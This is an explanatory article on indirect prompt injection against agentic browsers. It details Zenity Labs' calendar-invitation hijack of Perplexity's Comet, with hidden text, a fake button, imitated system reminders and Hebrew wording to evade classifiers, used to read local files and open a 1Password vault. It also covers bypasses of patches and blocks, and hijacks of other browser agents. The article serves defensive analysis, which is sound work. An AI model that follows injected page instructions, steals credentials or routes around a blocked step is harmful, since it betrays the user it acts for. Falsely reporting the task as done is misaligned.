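# Prompt injection against agentic browsers and LLM judges: the calendar-invitation hijack, related attacks and the defences tested

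## How text on a page can take over a browser agent

An agentic browser is a web browser with a built-in AI agent that can read pages, click, type and navigate for its user. Perplexity's Comet and OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas are examples, and Google has added an agent based on its Gemini models to Chrome. The user writes a request in ordinary language, and a large language model (LLM), the kind of system that runs chatbots, picks the clicks and keystrokes that should fulfil it. The agent usually works inside accounts where the user has already signed in. This access lets it book, reply and file things without asking for passwords, which is most of its appeal but also the source of most of the danger.

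Indirect prompt injection is an attack in which a third party places instructions in content that a model reads while doing someone else's task. The content may be a web page, a product review, an email or a calendar entry. The planted text is called the injection. If the model follows it, websites can accept the resulting clicks and page loads as the user's own.

In an invented example, Ana has booked a holiday flat, and the host has emailed her the door code. She asks her browser's agent to read the flat's reviews on the rental site and tell her whether parking is free. A burglar has posted one of the reviews, and in it he instructs AI agents to find the door code in the guest's email and then open a page on his own website with the code added to the end of the address.

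### The agent loop

Hossen (2026), in *The Agent Clicks Approve*, describes a browser agent as a loop around a model. Spelled out, it runs like this:

1. The user states the task once, at the start. (Ana's is the question about parking.)
2. The harness, meaning the ordinary program code around the model, converts the current page into something the model can take in.
3. The model receives that version of the page together with the task and a record of earlier steps, and returns one or more actions: click this, type that, open this address, finish.
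4. The harness carries out the action in the browser.
5. The page changes or a new one loads, and the harness goes back to step 2.

Step 2 can work in several ways. The crudest is to give the model the page's HTML, the markup from which the browser draws the page, but HTML is bulky. *Building Browser Agents* (Vardanyan, 2025) gives the example of a single form field, labelled "Total Weight (kg)", that takes more than 100 lines of HTML. Another way is to give the model the accessibility tree, a stripped-down outline of headings, buttons and text boxes that browsers maintain for screen readers. The same field takes two entries in the tree, each with a reference number. The model's reply amounts to "type this text into element 39", and the harness looks up that element and types the text.

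A screenshot is the other main option. The model selects a point on the screen, so it can handle charts and drawing tools that don't appear in the tree. However, Vardanyan reports that models often miss small targets such as the cells of a date picker. His own agent works from the tree and requests a screenshot when the tree is not enough.

Engineers chose these formats to make agents work, but the formats discard information that matters for security. Iqbal (2026) points out in *What It Is, Not What It Says* that a browser tracks which party supplied each frame of a page and what each element can do, but after the conversion an advertisement and the site's own checkout button are both just text. Text that a human visitor cannot see may still be in the markup and so may reach the model.

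The agent also keeps a record of the user's instructions, what it observed and how it responded at each step. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls this the interaction history. The agent needs it to copy an order number from one tab into a form in another, but it also keeps anything the agent has read on one site available when it visits the next.

### Instructions and data in one stream

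By the time Ana's request reaches the model, the harness has combined the developer's rules, her question and all the reviews into a single sequence of tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes. The model then continues that sequence. The harness can mark where the reviews begin and end and warn that they are untrusted, but the markers and the warning are only more tokens. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) argued in December 2025 that a model has no inherent distinction between data and instruction. In its view, developers who highlight the data, or train models to rank instructions above it, are adding that distinction on top of a technology that lacks it.

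That argument rests on a comparison with SQL injection, an old attack in which a website pastes a visitor's text into a database command and the text contains a command of its own. Programmers can prevent this with libraries that keep a visitor's text from ever running as a command. The NCSC thinks prompt injection may never have an equally complete fix. The programmer Simon Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection because both mix trusted and untrusted text. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) distinguishes it from jailbreaking, where a user tricks a model into embarrassing output. In Ana's case, the user is the victim of the theft and has done nothing wrong.

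Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the term "indirect" prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. Earlier work had assumed that the attacker was the person typing to the model. Greshake and colleagues observed that when an application fetches outside material and feeds it to the model, an attacker can leave instructions where the application will fetch them, without needing access to the application itself. They called this passive delivery, and the burglar's review is an example. In active delivery, the attacker sends the text to the victim, for instance by email or, as in the attack on Comet described below, in a calendar invitation. An attacker can also persuade users to paste the text in themselves, or hide it in an image or an encoding. Greshake and colleagues also suggested that an attacker might only have to state a goal and could let the model work out the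 steps. This is plausible for a browser agent, which is built to do that.

### Sessions and the same-origin policy

When the agent follows the burglar's instruction, no login page stops it, because Ana has an authenticated session with her email provider, meaning the site already treats her browser as the logged-in user. MDN's *Session management*, part of a standard reference for web developers, explains that after login the server creates a session ID. The browser usually stores this ID in a cookie, a small piece of data it sends automatically with each request to that site. The server looks up the ID and decides what the visitor may do. *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*, a January 2026 analysis by the security firm Trail of Bits, reports that current agentic browsers reuse those cookies for the agent's requests, so neither the agent nor the burglar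 needs Ana's password.

Computer scientists have long called a program in this position a confused deputy. Hossen retells the original story, in which a compiler had permission to write to a billing file and let users choose the name of its output file. When a user chose the billing file's name, the compiler used its own permission to overwrite that file, without checking whether the user was allowed to write to it. Ana's browser similarly uses the authority of her session on a target specified in the review.

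Browsers have a same-origin policy, which stops code from one website reading another website's content. An origin is the combination of scheme, host and port in a web address, such as `https`, `mail.example.com` and 443. WHATWG's *Loading web pages*, a chapter of the HTML standard, illustrates the policy with a charity's site and a bank's site. If a page on one tries to examine a page on the other, the browser returns a security error.

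The policy has two gaps that matter for Ana. The first is that it restricts reading far more than sending. W3C's *Same Origin Policy* explains that one origin may generally send information to another, because banning this would also ban links between sites. So the browser treats a request to the burglar's website as ordinary, even if the address contains a door code.

The policy has another gap: it governs scripts, and an agent isn't a script. Wang and colleagues note that the policy has never covered a person who copies text from one page and pastes it into another, since the person is aware of the transfer and authorises it. The agent makes this kind of transfer automatically. It reads the review on the rental site, opens Ana's inbox as a normal page visit, and then opens a third address. No script from one origin reads another origin's page, so the browser has nothing to block.

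### The three conditions for theft

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a compact statement of what the burglar needs. An attacker can steal data through an agent that

- reads untrusted content,
- can reach private data, and
- can send something out.

Security specialists call sending the data out "exfiltration". Loading a web page can be enough, because the server receives the full address, which can contain the data. If any one of the three conditions is missing, Ana's door code is safe.

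If the harness shows the agent only text from the rental company and drops the guests' reviews, the burglar's instruction never reaches the model. If the agent instead runs in a separate browser profile where Ana hasn't signed in to anything, it may still follow the instruction, but it will find a login form when it opens her email provider's site. If the harness blocks every address outside the rental site and Ana's webmail, and blocks posting or sending anything on those two, the agent can read the door code but can't get it to the burglar.

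Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) applies the same exercise to an imaginary email assistant and draws a design rule from it. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of the three properties, and if a task needs all three, a human or some other reliable check should supervise. Meta defines the third property more broadly than Willison does, as the ability to change state or communicate externally. The broader definition is useful because it covers harms other than theft. For example, if an injected instruction made the agent cancel Ana's booking, she would lose her holiday even though no data had left the browser.

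Each of these removals has a drawback. An agent that can't read guests' reviews can't answer Ana's question if only the guests mention parking. Trail of Bits concedes that a signed-out agent loses much of the convenience that makes people want one. Blocking every way of sending data out is hard, because Willison calls the possibilities almost limitless. They include a request to an online service, an image the browser loads, and even a link that the user clicks. A list of permitted sites also has to exclude public comment boxes on those sites, since an attacker can read the comments.

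### Hard and soft boundaries

The removals in Ana's story all rely on ordinary code, so each is a hard boundary, a limit that holds whatever the model decides. A soft boundary depends on a model recognising an attack or declining to act. The terms come from *Why Aren’t We Making Any Progress In Security From AI*, by researchers at Zenity Labs who test AI products by attacking them. According to them, a hard boundary fails only through a software bug, which someone can find and fix, whereas a soft boundary is statistical and some attack will always get past it without exploiting a bug. Training a model to ignore injected instructions produces a soft boundary, and so does telling it to ignore them in its prompt.

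Trail of Bits proposes a hard boundary modelled on the same-origin policy. The harness would keep a list of every origin whose content has entered the conversation. The agent could make requests freely while the list was empty, only to the listed origin if there was one, and not at all if there were two or more. Under this rule, Ana's agent could not open her inbox after reading the reviews, whatever the burglar had written. It also couldn't compare prices at two shops, which shows why vendors hesitate to adopt it. Zenity Labs admits that hard boundaries make agents less useful and says market pressure has led vendors to remove several of them, while soft boundaries are easy to apply anywhere and work most of the time.

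Real products mix the two. If code enforces a list of permitted sites but a model draws up the list, the enforcement is hard but the list is soft. Iqbal raises this objection to defences in which a model labels the untrusted parts of a page, because they rely on the same judgment that the attacker is trying to mislead. Similarly, code can guarantee that the agent waits for the user to answer a confirmation prompt, but Meta warns that the user may click yes without reading it.

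### Where an LLM judge can sit

Many defences add a second model, such as a detector or an LLM judge. A detector is a classifier or prompted model that labels content according to whether it contains an injection. An LLM judge is a language model whose assessment of content or a proposed action determines whether the system proceeds. A detector that is a language model also acts as a judge if the harness blocks pages based on its labels.

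A judge can screen incoming content, such as the reviews, before the agent reads it. This is the best position for detecting an injection, but it also lets the attacker target the judge directly, because the attacker's text enters the judge's token stream too.

A check can examine each proposed action after the model chooses it and before the harness carries it out. It might see only that Ana asked about parking and that the agent is about to open her email, which is odd enough to refuse without reading the review. But with so little context, the check may also refuse steps that make sense, and if the developer supplies more context, that context may include some of the attacker's words.

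The last place for a judge is on outgoing text, such as a form, a message or a URL with data appended, where it looks for private data. But a four-digit door code looks like any other number, and an agent can encode what it sends. Users also often want their agents to send private data, such as a name when booking a flat.

The judge is a soft boundary in all of these places, even when the harness always enforces its verdict. Iqbal also wants oversight of what goes into the model, what the model can do with it and what comes out, and concludes that this oversight belongs in code that page content cannot override. Meta prefers conventional software limits and human approval for now, but is researching "oversight agents" that could take over some of the approvals.

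### Two rates, and how to read them

The attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of tasks, in which the attacker reaches the goal. If an attacker tries ten injections on each of 20 tasks and exactly one works on each task, the success rate is 10% by attempts but 100% by tasks. The rate also depends on what counts as reaching the goal. Hossen counts a success only when the service on the receiving end completes the unauthorised action, which is stricter than counting every agent that starts to follow an injection.

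Low success rates per attempt also add up. If each attempt has a 1% chance and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. An adaptive attacker, who revises the injection after seeing how the agent or its defence responds, should do better. Vardanyan considers even a 1% rate unacceptable for an agent with access to someone's bank, email and employer.

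The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that a detector or judge flags. For a judge of actions, a harmless item is a step that the user's task called for, so blocking it keeps the agent from doing its job. Even a low false-positive rate can produce mostly false alarms, because injections are presumably rare among the pages people visit. Suppose one page in 10,000 carries an injection, and a detector catches 95% of injections with a false-positive rate of 1%. Over 10,000 pages, it will raise about 100 false alarms and probably one real one. A developer can make the detector less sensitive to reduce false alarms, but then more injections get through, so the detection rate and the false-positive rate each mean little without the other.

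## The calendar invitation that made Comet read local files

Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser* describes an attack in which a calendar invitation made Perplexity's Comet read a file on the user's computer and send its contents to the attacker. The user only had to ask Comet to accept the meeting. The researchers reported the attack to Perplexity on 22 October 2025 and published it on 3 March 2026, after Perplexity had blocked it.

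### How a browser agent comes to open local files

Most browser addresses begin with `https://` and lead to a website, but one that begins with `file://` leads to a folder or document on the user's own disk, which the browser displays much like a web page. These addresses posed problems long before AI agents, although a person normally had to choose to open one. text/plain's *Restrictions on File Urls* (2019) notes that the same-origin policy for them is poorly defined and differs between browsers, and that opening a local file can start another program dangerously or unexpectedly.

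Before writing any injection, Zenity Labs checked what Comet could do. Comet showed the same folder view as any other browser when a person opened a local path, and its agent could also open the path when asked and move from folder to folder. *Perplexity AI Browser Flaw Could Let Calendar Invites Access Local Files* (Jungco, 2026) reports that Michael Bargury, Zenity's co-founder and chief technology officer, told The Register that Perplexity had not restricted the agent's access to the file system.

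Since no access control stood in the way, the researchers only had to make opening a local folder look like part of the model's task. The other conditions for theft were already in place, since Comet read text from strangers in the user's calendar and could send data out by loading a page. For the private data, the researchers planted a file of dummy credentials, like the password lists people leave in a Documents folder.

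### What each part of the invitation did

A calendar event has fixed fields, such as the time, and a free-text description that the sender fills in. Zenity Labs put its injection in the description, below a plausible notice of a job interview. The notice listed a candidate's name, a software engineering post, two interviewers, an agenda and a time.

A long run of blank lines followed the notice and pushed the rest of the text out of view. To read it, a person would have had to open the description and scroll past what looked like its end. Comet's model received the whole description, including the text below the blank lines.

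Under the gap, the researchers wrote a line of text that imitated a button. It had an invented reference number and resembled the entries Comet's harness uses to list a page's clickable elements for the model. The model worked from the converted page, so the line looked like any other control, whether or not Google Calendar allows buttons in a description. The fake button's label directed the agent to a website the researchers controlled, supposedly to accept the meeting.

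The label also included an instruction to open the site in the background. Comet has a mode in which the agent works in a side panel while the main page stays unchanged, and Zenity Labs found that the word "background" was enough to trigger it, so the user would still see the calendar.

The last part imitated Comet's own reminders. Zenity Labs had extracted Comet's system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model, and noticed that Comet uses a particular tagged block to pass reminders to the model while it works. The researchers copied the format and filled it with three reminders of their own:

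- that the calendar's real "Yes" button was broken,
- that accepting the meeting would involve opening links and files, and
- that the agent should follow the instructions on the website.

The claim that the button was broken gave the agent a reason not to accept the invitation in the normal way. The line about files provided context for a later step that would otherwise have seemed unexplained.

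The instructions on the website were in Hebrew. Zenity Labs had found that changing the language made it easier to get past the guardrails against injection. The researchers later found the same weakness in ChatGPT Atlas, where the injection classifier caught their English text but barely reacted to the same text in Hebrew.

### From the request to the loss of the file

The invitation contained no instruction to steal anything. Zenity Labs calls it a bridge, whose purpose was to get the agent to the website, where the researchers could write at whatever length they liked. The full sequence ran as follows:

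1. The user asks Comet to accept the meeting.
2. The agent reads the event, follows the fake button and opens the researchers' website in the background.
3. The website has a real button for accepting the meeting. The agent clicks it, and the site redirects the agent to a `file://` address.
4. The text on the site presents the next part as a treasure hunt, in which looking through folders is both allowed and necessary. The agent searches until it finds the file that fits the clues. (The researchers avoided words such as "password" and described the file indirectly, partly in Hebrew.)
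5. The agent opens the file and reads it. The game requires a "code", which the agent constructs from the file's contents.
6. The agent adds the code to the end of a web address and loads the page, which delivers the data to the attacker's server.

Comet performs each of these steps in ordinary use. The final page load needed no special permission and triggered no confirmation prompt. Zenity's *PerplexedBrowser*, a companion post for businesses, reports that the whole sequence takes under a minute.

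In one version of the attack, Comet displayed a warning, but only after the data had been sent. In another, which ran entirely in the background, it displayed none. The companion post concludes that Comet failed at control, since the system had recognised that something was wrong. Zenity doesn't say whether the warning came from a separate detector or the agent's own model. Either way, detection can protect the user only if the harness holds the action back until the check is complete.

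### Intent collision

Zenity Labs calls its method intent collision, meaning that the agent merges the user's harmless request with an attacker's instructions into one plan and has no reliable way to tell which part came from whom.

The model's task stayed the same throughout this attack. The user wanted the meeting accepted, and the attacker supplied a false account of how to accept it. The model followed that account, in which visiting a website, opening a folder and loading one last page were all steps towards accepting the meeting. A cruder injection tells the model to drop its task and do something else, which gives a detector an obvious thing to look for. According to SC World's *Agentic anarchy* (2026), Bargury prefers the word "persuasion" to "injection", and it describes this attack better.

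The method also makes the agent's actions harder for an LLM judge to assess. Accepting a meeting doesn't normally involve opening a folder, but a judge that had also read the invitation would find an explanation there for doing so.

It is hard to tell how much of the elaborate construction was necessary. Zenity Labs reports no trials that removed the blank lines, the imitation reminders or the Hebrew one at a time. *Grand Theft Atlas*, Zenity Labs' later post about the attack on ChatGPT Atlas, mentions that a naive page that spelled out the instructions had been enough against Comet. The treasure hunt may therefore have been unnecessary against Comet, or it may have mattered mainly for making the attack work across many different requests.

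### Did the attack need no clicks?

Zenity calls the attack "zero-click", which in phone security usually means that a phone can be compromised just by receiving a message, without the owner doing anything. This attack doesn't fit that meaning, since it starts when a user asks the agent to perform a routine task, as Zenity (2026) writes in its press release. In the next sentence, Zenity writes that the attack requires no prompts or user interaction, which contradicts the first statement if taken literally.

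TechRadar's *Experts say Perplexity's AI Comet browser can be hijacked* explains the term more loosely, as meaning that the victim doesn't have to run a malicious command or program. The label is fair in that sense, and it separates Zenity's attack, whose victim never saw a strange link, from others on the same browser. Gispan (2025), in *Is Perplexity Comet Safe?*, describes an attack in which the user had to open a link that the attacker had prepared, which people can at least try to avoid. Comet then treated part of the link's address as instructions and could send out email and calendar data.

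The attack worked only if the target used Comet, was signed in to the calendar, had the event in it and asked the agent to deal with it. Someone who opened the same invitation and clicked "Yes" by hand would have lost nothing. The attacker also had to wait for the user to make the request. It is more accurate to say that the attack needed one ordinary request and no malicious click.

The Decoder's *A calendar invite is all it took to hijack Perplexity's Comet browser* lists emails, documents, websites and uploaded files as other possible carriers of the attack, if Comet processes them as part of a task.

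### The patch and the gap in it

Perplexity received the report through Bugcrowd, a platform that handles vulnerability reports for companies. A month later, on 21 November, Bugcrowd raised the report's severity to P1, the highest grade. Perplexity contacted Zenity Labs on 4 December to acknowledge the vulnerability and say it was working on a fix.

On 23 January 2026, Perplexity fixed this by changing the browser's code so that the agent could no longer open or work in `file://` addresses, though the user still could. Zenity Labs welcomed this hard boundary and praised Perplexity for treating its own agent as untrusted.

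On 27 January, Zenity Labs confirmed that the original route was closed and reported another. Putting `view-source:` in front of an address makes a browser show the page's code. With that prefix in front of a local address, the agent could again move through the user's folders. Perplexity began work on the gap the same day and issued another patch on 11 February. On 13 February, 114 days after the first report, Zenity Labs confirmed that the patch worked. It had meanwhile extended its publication deadline from 90 days to 120.

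Zenity says in *PleaseFix Vulnerabilities*, an overview of its browser research, that it got past the file block twice, first with the `view-source:` prefix and then by adding a file-type ending to the address. It reported the second bypass to Perplexity but gives no date for that bypass or for a repair. SC World wrote in August 2026 that Perplexity had fixed the flaw that gave Comet access to local files, but did not mention the bypasses.

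Both gaps were in Perplexity's code, not in the model's behaviour. Perplexity wanted to keep the agent from accessing the disk, but its code appears to have checked whether an address matched a forbidden pattern. This is an inference from the two bypasses, because Zenity hasn't published the patch. Several addresses can lead to the same file, and a list of forbidden addresses blocks only those its author thought of.

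A developer can replace the blocklist with a rule that permits only addresses beginning with `http://` or `https://`. This would stop the `view-source:` variant even if nobody had foreseen it. The developer can also run the check after the browser has worked out what an address leads to. The strictest option is to run the agent in a process that has no permission to read the disk. But an agent confined to the web can't help with a PDF that the user has saved.

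Even a perfect filter on the agent's navigation would stop only attacks that use navigation. Security researchers at Hacktron found a separate flaw in Comet. An internal test function accepted local addresses and could give an attacker the contents of local files.

The patch also removed only one of the conditions for theft. Comet still had to read invitations and load web pages to be useful, so an injected instruction could still reach the model, and data could still leave in the address of a page it loaded. Perplexity made the agent ask for confirmation more often before sensitive actions, but Zenity Labs classes this as a soft boundary. The agent could also still reach private data in the user's signed-in accounts, including the 1Password vault that Zenity Labs opened with a similar invitation.

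### How far the evidence goes

Zenity Labs carried out the attack between two of its own Google accounts, one as the attacker and one as the victim. It sent repeated invitations, revising the text and testing it with various harmless requests to see when Comet's guardrails blocked the injection, until it worked "reliably", in the researchers' word. They give no number of trials or success rate, so it is unknown how often the final invitation would have worked on a stranger.

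The repeated trials are still a realistic part of the threat, because a real attacker could install Comet, rehearse on a private account for as long as necessary, and then send the target a single polished invitation. A success rate averaged over the rehearsals would understate the danger to that target. Zenity Labs points out that rehearsing creates a lot of detectable activity, which gives a vendor a good chance to spot the attacker.

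Zenity has a commercial interest in the result because it sells software for monitoring and restricting AI agents. Its companion post describes the attack and then the product. The post also lists harms attackers could have caused, such as stealing cloud credentials and source code, but mentions no real victim.

Perplexity had an interest in playing down the attack, but according to Zenity Labs, the company reproduced it, classified it as critical and changed its code. That is good evidence that the attack worked, though it doesn't show how often. Work by Trail of Bits also supports the broader claim about agentic browsers. In January 2026, it demonstrated data theft through other weaknesses of the same general kind, but didn't name the products because the vendors had declined coordinated disclosure.

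### The same technique on other browsers

Zenity groups its Comet attacks with others under the name PleaseFix, a play on ClickFix. In a ClickFix attack, a criminal displays a fake error and prompts the user to paste in a command that supposedly fixes it. The invitation uses much the same trick on an agent, with a story about a broken "Yes" button.

Bargury and his colleague Stav Cohen presented the wider research at the Black Hat security conference in Las Vegas on 5 August 2026. Zenity (2026) says that PleaseFix affected every major agentic browser its team tested, including Claude in Chrome (Anthropic's browser extension), Comet and Atlas. CTech's *Israeli researchers uncover zero-click attacks targeting AI browsers* lists all five, adding Gemini in Chrome and Microsoft's Copilot in Edge. The table combines the demonstrations that Zenity and SC World describe.

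| Product | Examples of what the hijacked agent did |
|---|---|
| Comet | Leaked local files and vault passwords; gave the attacker control of the computer |
| Claude in Chrome | Leaked Gmail messages, shared the user's Google Drive, helped take over Slack, X and Claude accounts |
| ChatGPT Atlas | Sent phishing messages from the user's WhatsApp; arranged an Amazon order for the attacker |
| Gemini in Chrome | Deleted the user's servers at Amazon Web Services; gave the attacker control of the computer |
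| Copilot in Edge | Opened a website that ran malware; corrupted a database; leaked the browsing history |

Atlas is the most informative case, because Zenity Labs considered it the most hardened browser it had tested. The attack began with a comment under a post on X and an ordinary request from the user, such as signing up for a newsletter mentioned in the thread. Atlas refused the simple kind of page that had worked on Comet. It also had a classifier for injections, a check on whether the user meant to act on a sensitive site, and a system prompt rule to ask before sending a message. These were all soft boundaries, and the researchers got past them by changing the wording and presentation until the attacker's steps appeared to be what the user wanted.

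They could not get past the last step of an Amazon purchase. Atlas's code stopped the agent from pressing the final button, and after a couple of days of trying they gave up on it. Instead, they had Atlas ask Rufus, Amazon's own shopping assistant, to place the order, and Rufus did. As with Comet's file block, the code had closed one route and left the result available by another. (SC World reports that Rufus swapped a cheap item for an Xbox. According to Zenity Labs, the order was for a tablet, and Rufus merely described it wrongly.)

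The researchers ran into blocked addresses again when they tried to reach localhost, the address a computer uses for programs running on itself, where developers often run powerful tools. Zenity reports that Comet opened such pages freely, while Edge and Gemini in Chrome tried to block them, but the researchers soon got around the blocks. SC World nevertheless thought Gemini came out best. The team could not get it to tamper with local files and struggled to make it connect to a malicious address. That praise is hard to reconcile with Zenity's claim that the company gained control of a computer through Gemini and a local programming tool, unless SC World meant only direct access to files.

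Zenity's "zero-click" label doesn't fit every attack in the family. HistoryFixing takes a single click, by either the user or the agent, according to Zenity's overview. It plants false entries in the browser's history, which the agent later reads as facts about the user.

The vendors disagreed about whether they had anything to repair. According to SC World, Google patched everything that Zenity reported and paid a bounty of $1,000. The others said they could not reproduce some flaws, did not think them worth fixing or had seen them before. SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* reported that the flaws in Atlas and Claude were still unpatched when Zenity published them, and that the Claude flaws had been classified as "informative". OpenAI had acknowledged "meaningful risks" in February 2026, and by August it was retiring Atlas.

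In the abstract of a later talk, *PleaseFix*, Bargury (2026) calls the agents' broad access a set of "design choices, not vulnerabilities", with the model's safety training as the main protection. He says that some vendors' filters and human reviews made the attacks meaningfully harder, and that the talk will explain how the researchers got around them.

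## The calendar invitation that opened a 1Password vault

On 3 November 2025, twelve days after reporting the file attack on Comet, Zenity Labs reported another attack to Perplexity and to 1Password, whose password manager keeps a person's logins in an encrypted vault and fills them in on websites. The researchers used the same kind of calendar invitation, and again the user only had to ask Comet to deal with the meeting. This time, the agent opened the user's vault on 1Password's website. In one version it sent the attacker a stored password, and in another it handed over the whole account.

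The researchers chose 1Password because Perplexity had announced a partnership with the company in September 2025, which brought 1Password's browser extension into Comet. In its own announcement, 1Password called the partnership an example of "secure-by-default innovation" and promised existing customers early access to Comet.

### Why the Secret Key did not help

Two secrets protect a 1Password account, an account password that the user chooses and a Secret Key that the user's device generates. 1Password can't recover the Secret Key, and nobody is likely to guess it. Signing in on a new device requires both secrets, so a thief who has only the password can't open the vault from another computer.

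This works well against an outsider at the login page, but Comet's agent ran in a browser where the user had already unlocked the 1Password extension. In the configuration Zenity Labs tested, the extension stayed unlocked for up to eight hours by default. While unlocked, it also signed the browser in to 1Password.com, the web version of the vault, without further input from the user.

According to a later advisory from 1Password, the page for automatic sign-in requests authentication details from the extension, which checks that the request comes from one of 1Password's own sites and then supplies them. In Zenity's attack the site was genuine, so the check passed. The exchange doesn't show whether a person or an agent opened the page.

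The extension has defences against hostile websites. 1Password says on its browser security page that the extension runs in a sandbox that scripts on web pages can't reach, and that only the user can open its pop-up window. But 1Password also says there that it assumes the user trusts the browser. With an agentic browser, that means also trusting an agent that strangers can influence through the text it reads. Comet's agent could use the vault's website as any signed-in visitor would, so it didn't have to break into the extension.

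The lock timer offers less protection than it seems to. According to 1Password's help page on locking, the timer counts the minutes in which nobody touches the keyboard, mouse or trackpad. A user who keeps working while Comet handles a meeting in the background therefore also keeps the extension unlocked for the agent.

### One stolen login

The invitation was built like the one in the file attack, except that its description now contained the full instructions. The researchers wrote the instructions in a mixture of Hebrew and English, as a story in which a character called Alice guides her assistant. Zenity Labs describes the following sequence:

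1. Comet follows the link in the invitation and continues to 1Password's website, where the extension signs it in.
2. The agent searches the vault for a login and opens the entry.
3. It switches the entry to edit mode and reveals the password, which the site masks by default.
4. It adds the username and password to a web address on the researchers' server and opens that address, supposedly to confirm the meeting.
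5. It returns to the calendar and reports that the task is complete.

Masking a password hides it from someone looking over the user's shoulder, but an agent that can click wherever the user can is able to unmask it.

1Password's advisory on the attack, *Security advisory for AI-assisted browsing interactions with the 1Password browser extension* (Hall and Sen, 2026), notes that the extension still fills a login only on the websites saved with it, gives access to one item at a time, and has no command for exporting everything. These limits had little bearing on this theft, because the agent read the password in the web vault and never needed the extension to fill in that login. The agent could also, in principle, have opened one entry after another.

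How much an attacker could steal this way in practice is less clear. Zenity Labs demonstrated the theft of one login and argued that the same steps could leak more. SC World later wrote that the researchers could steal every password in the account. The takeover described next would give an attacker the whole vault, but Zenity's post doesn't show an agent extracting all the entries one by one. It also gives no success rate for either version.

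### The takeover of the account

For the takeover, the researchers kept the invitation's basic design but changed the instructions to send Comet to the account settings. There the agent started a password change, used the extension to fill in the current password, and entered a new one that the attacker had chosen. After a password change, 1Password prompts the user to download an Emergency Kit, which contains the Secret Key. The agent took the Secret Key and the account's email address from there and sent them out by loading a web page.

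The attacker then had the email address, the new password and the Secret Key, which 1Password requires to log in on a new device. Websites usually require the current password before a change to confirm that the account's owner is making it, but here the extension supplied that password for the agent. The Secret Key is hard to guess, but the agent could look it up because it was acting as the owner, who needs access to the key.

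This is much worse than losing one login, which the user can change after noticing the theft. After a takeover, the user's password no longer works, and the attacker can read everything in the vault from another computer. People also use their vaults to store notes, API keys (codes that let programs use online services) and recovery codes for other accounts. Comet again told the user the meeting was settled.

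### Which control stops which outcome

Zenity Labs names two common protections that would have stopped the takeover. Multi-factor authentication requires further proof of identity at sign-in, such as a code from the user's phone, so an attacker with the new password and the Secret Key still couldn't have logged in. The agent could still have changed the password, and the user might have had to recover the account. Under single sign-on, where staff sign in through their employer's central account system, users can't reset their own password without an administrator's approval, so the agent couldn't have reset it either.

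Neither protection would have prevented the theft of the single login. Both apply when someone signs in or changes the account, but the agent took the login from a vault that was already open.

A second factor also has to be somewhere the agent can't reach. SC World reports that Zenity's researchers got Anthropic's Claude extension into accounts with multi-factor authentication by having it wait for the emailed one-time codes.

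Three other controls act earlier, before the agent gets into the vault:

- The user can turn off automatic sign-in to 1Password.com. The agent then arrives at a login page.
- The user can make the extension ask before filling in a password. The question appears in a pop-up that, according to Zenity Labs, the agentic browser can't see.
- The user can bar Comet's agent from chosen websites, including 1Password's, on a settings page that Perplexity added in response to the attack.

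The first two measures work best together. If only automatic sign-in is turned off, an unlocked extension might still fill in the account password on the login page. Zenity Labs says the attack would have been impossible with both measures in place. They would presumably give less protection to someone who had just signed in to the web vault by hand, since the vault would already be open to the agent.

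Zenity Labs considers site blocking the strongest of Perplexity's measures because it is a hard boundary. But the user has to identify and add each sensitive site by hand, and blocking webmail or a calendar would make Comet much less useful. A password manager is easy to block, since few tasks require an agent to access the vault.

| Control | Theft of one login | Takeover of the account |
|---|---|---|
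| Multi-factor authentication | Not stopped | Attacker can't sign in |
| Single sign-on | Not stopped | Agent can't change the password without an administrator |
| No automatic sign-in, plus a question before filling | Stopped | Stopped |
| Comet's agent barred from 1Password's site | Stopped | Stopped |
| Extension locked | Stopped | Stopped |

The last row comes from Hall and Sen, who advise users to lock the extension when they step away from the computer or browse untrusted content. That advice is hard for a Comet user to follow because the attack began with an ordinary calendar, which few people would consider untrusted.

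An employer's 1Password administrator can also set team policies that control whether staff may use automatic sign-in and whether they can download an Emergency Kit. Turning off those downloads might have stopped the agent from getting the Secret Key that way, but Zenity Labs doesn't report testing this.

### A flaw in 1Password or a risk of AI browsing?

1Password acknowledged the report within a day and began to investigate. On 24 November 2025 it concluded that the behaviour was not a vulnerability in its product or security model, but told the researchers that their report had contributed to changes it was planning. On 30 January 2026 it published its advisory, released the new option to disable automatic sign-in, and marked the report as resolved.

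In the advisory, Hall and Sen call the problem an "ecosystem-level risk" that arises when agents read untrusted content and act with the user's permissions. They argue that the attack broke neither 1Password's encryption nor its authentication, and that the extension did only what a signed-in user could have done. They say 1Password's approach is to set boundaries that don't depend on an AI system interpreting rules correctly.

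Zenity Labs largely accepts this, and says the attack abuses the security model of AI browsers in general and is not specific to 1Password. But its researchers object to the defaults. When they published in March 2026, the extension still stayed unlocked for hours and signed the browser in automatically unless the user found the new settings and changed them.

On 13 February 2026, Perplexity introduced site blocking, improved its detection of this kind of injection and made the agent ask for confirmation more often. The Decoder notes that users had to set up site blocking and 1Password's new options themselves, whereas Perplexity's block on local files, which addressed the file attack, was active for everyone.

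1Password is right that nobody broke its encryption, and most password managers with an unlocked extension would probably face a similar problem. Its argument is weaker on automatic sign-in, a convenience that 1Password designed and could change. The company had also encouraged customers to try Comet. Once it knew that an agent might be using the browser, its old assumption that the user trusts the browser needed re-examining.

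### What changed after March 2026

1Password has since disabled the automatic sign-in. In July 2026, hegguardo (2026) reported in *'Unlock 1Password.com using the extension' function missing*, a thread on 1Password's user forum, that the feature had stopped working and its option had disappeared from the settings. A 1Password employee confirmed in a pinned reply that the company had disabled it temporarily, so the old behaviour may return. While the feature is off, an agent sent to the web vault should arrive at a login page, even if the user doesn't know about Zenity's attack.

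1Password also fixed a separate weakness that the researcher Guy Fischman had reported in the same feature. The extension had accepted sign-in requests from any address on 1Password's domains, including some that showed marketing content hosted on other companies' platforms. According to 1Password, an attacker would first have had to break into one of those sites, and nobody had. Version 8.12.21 of the extension accepts requests only from the sign-in pages that need it. That change wouldn't have stopped Zenity's attack, because Comet used the real sign-in page.

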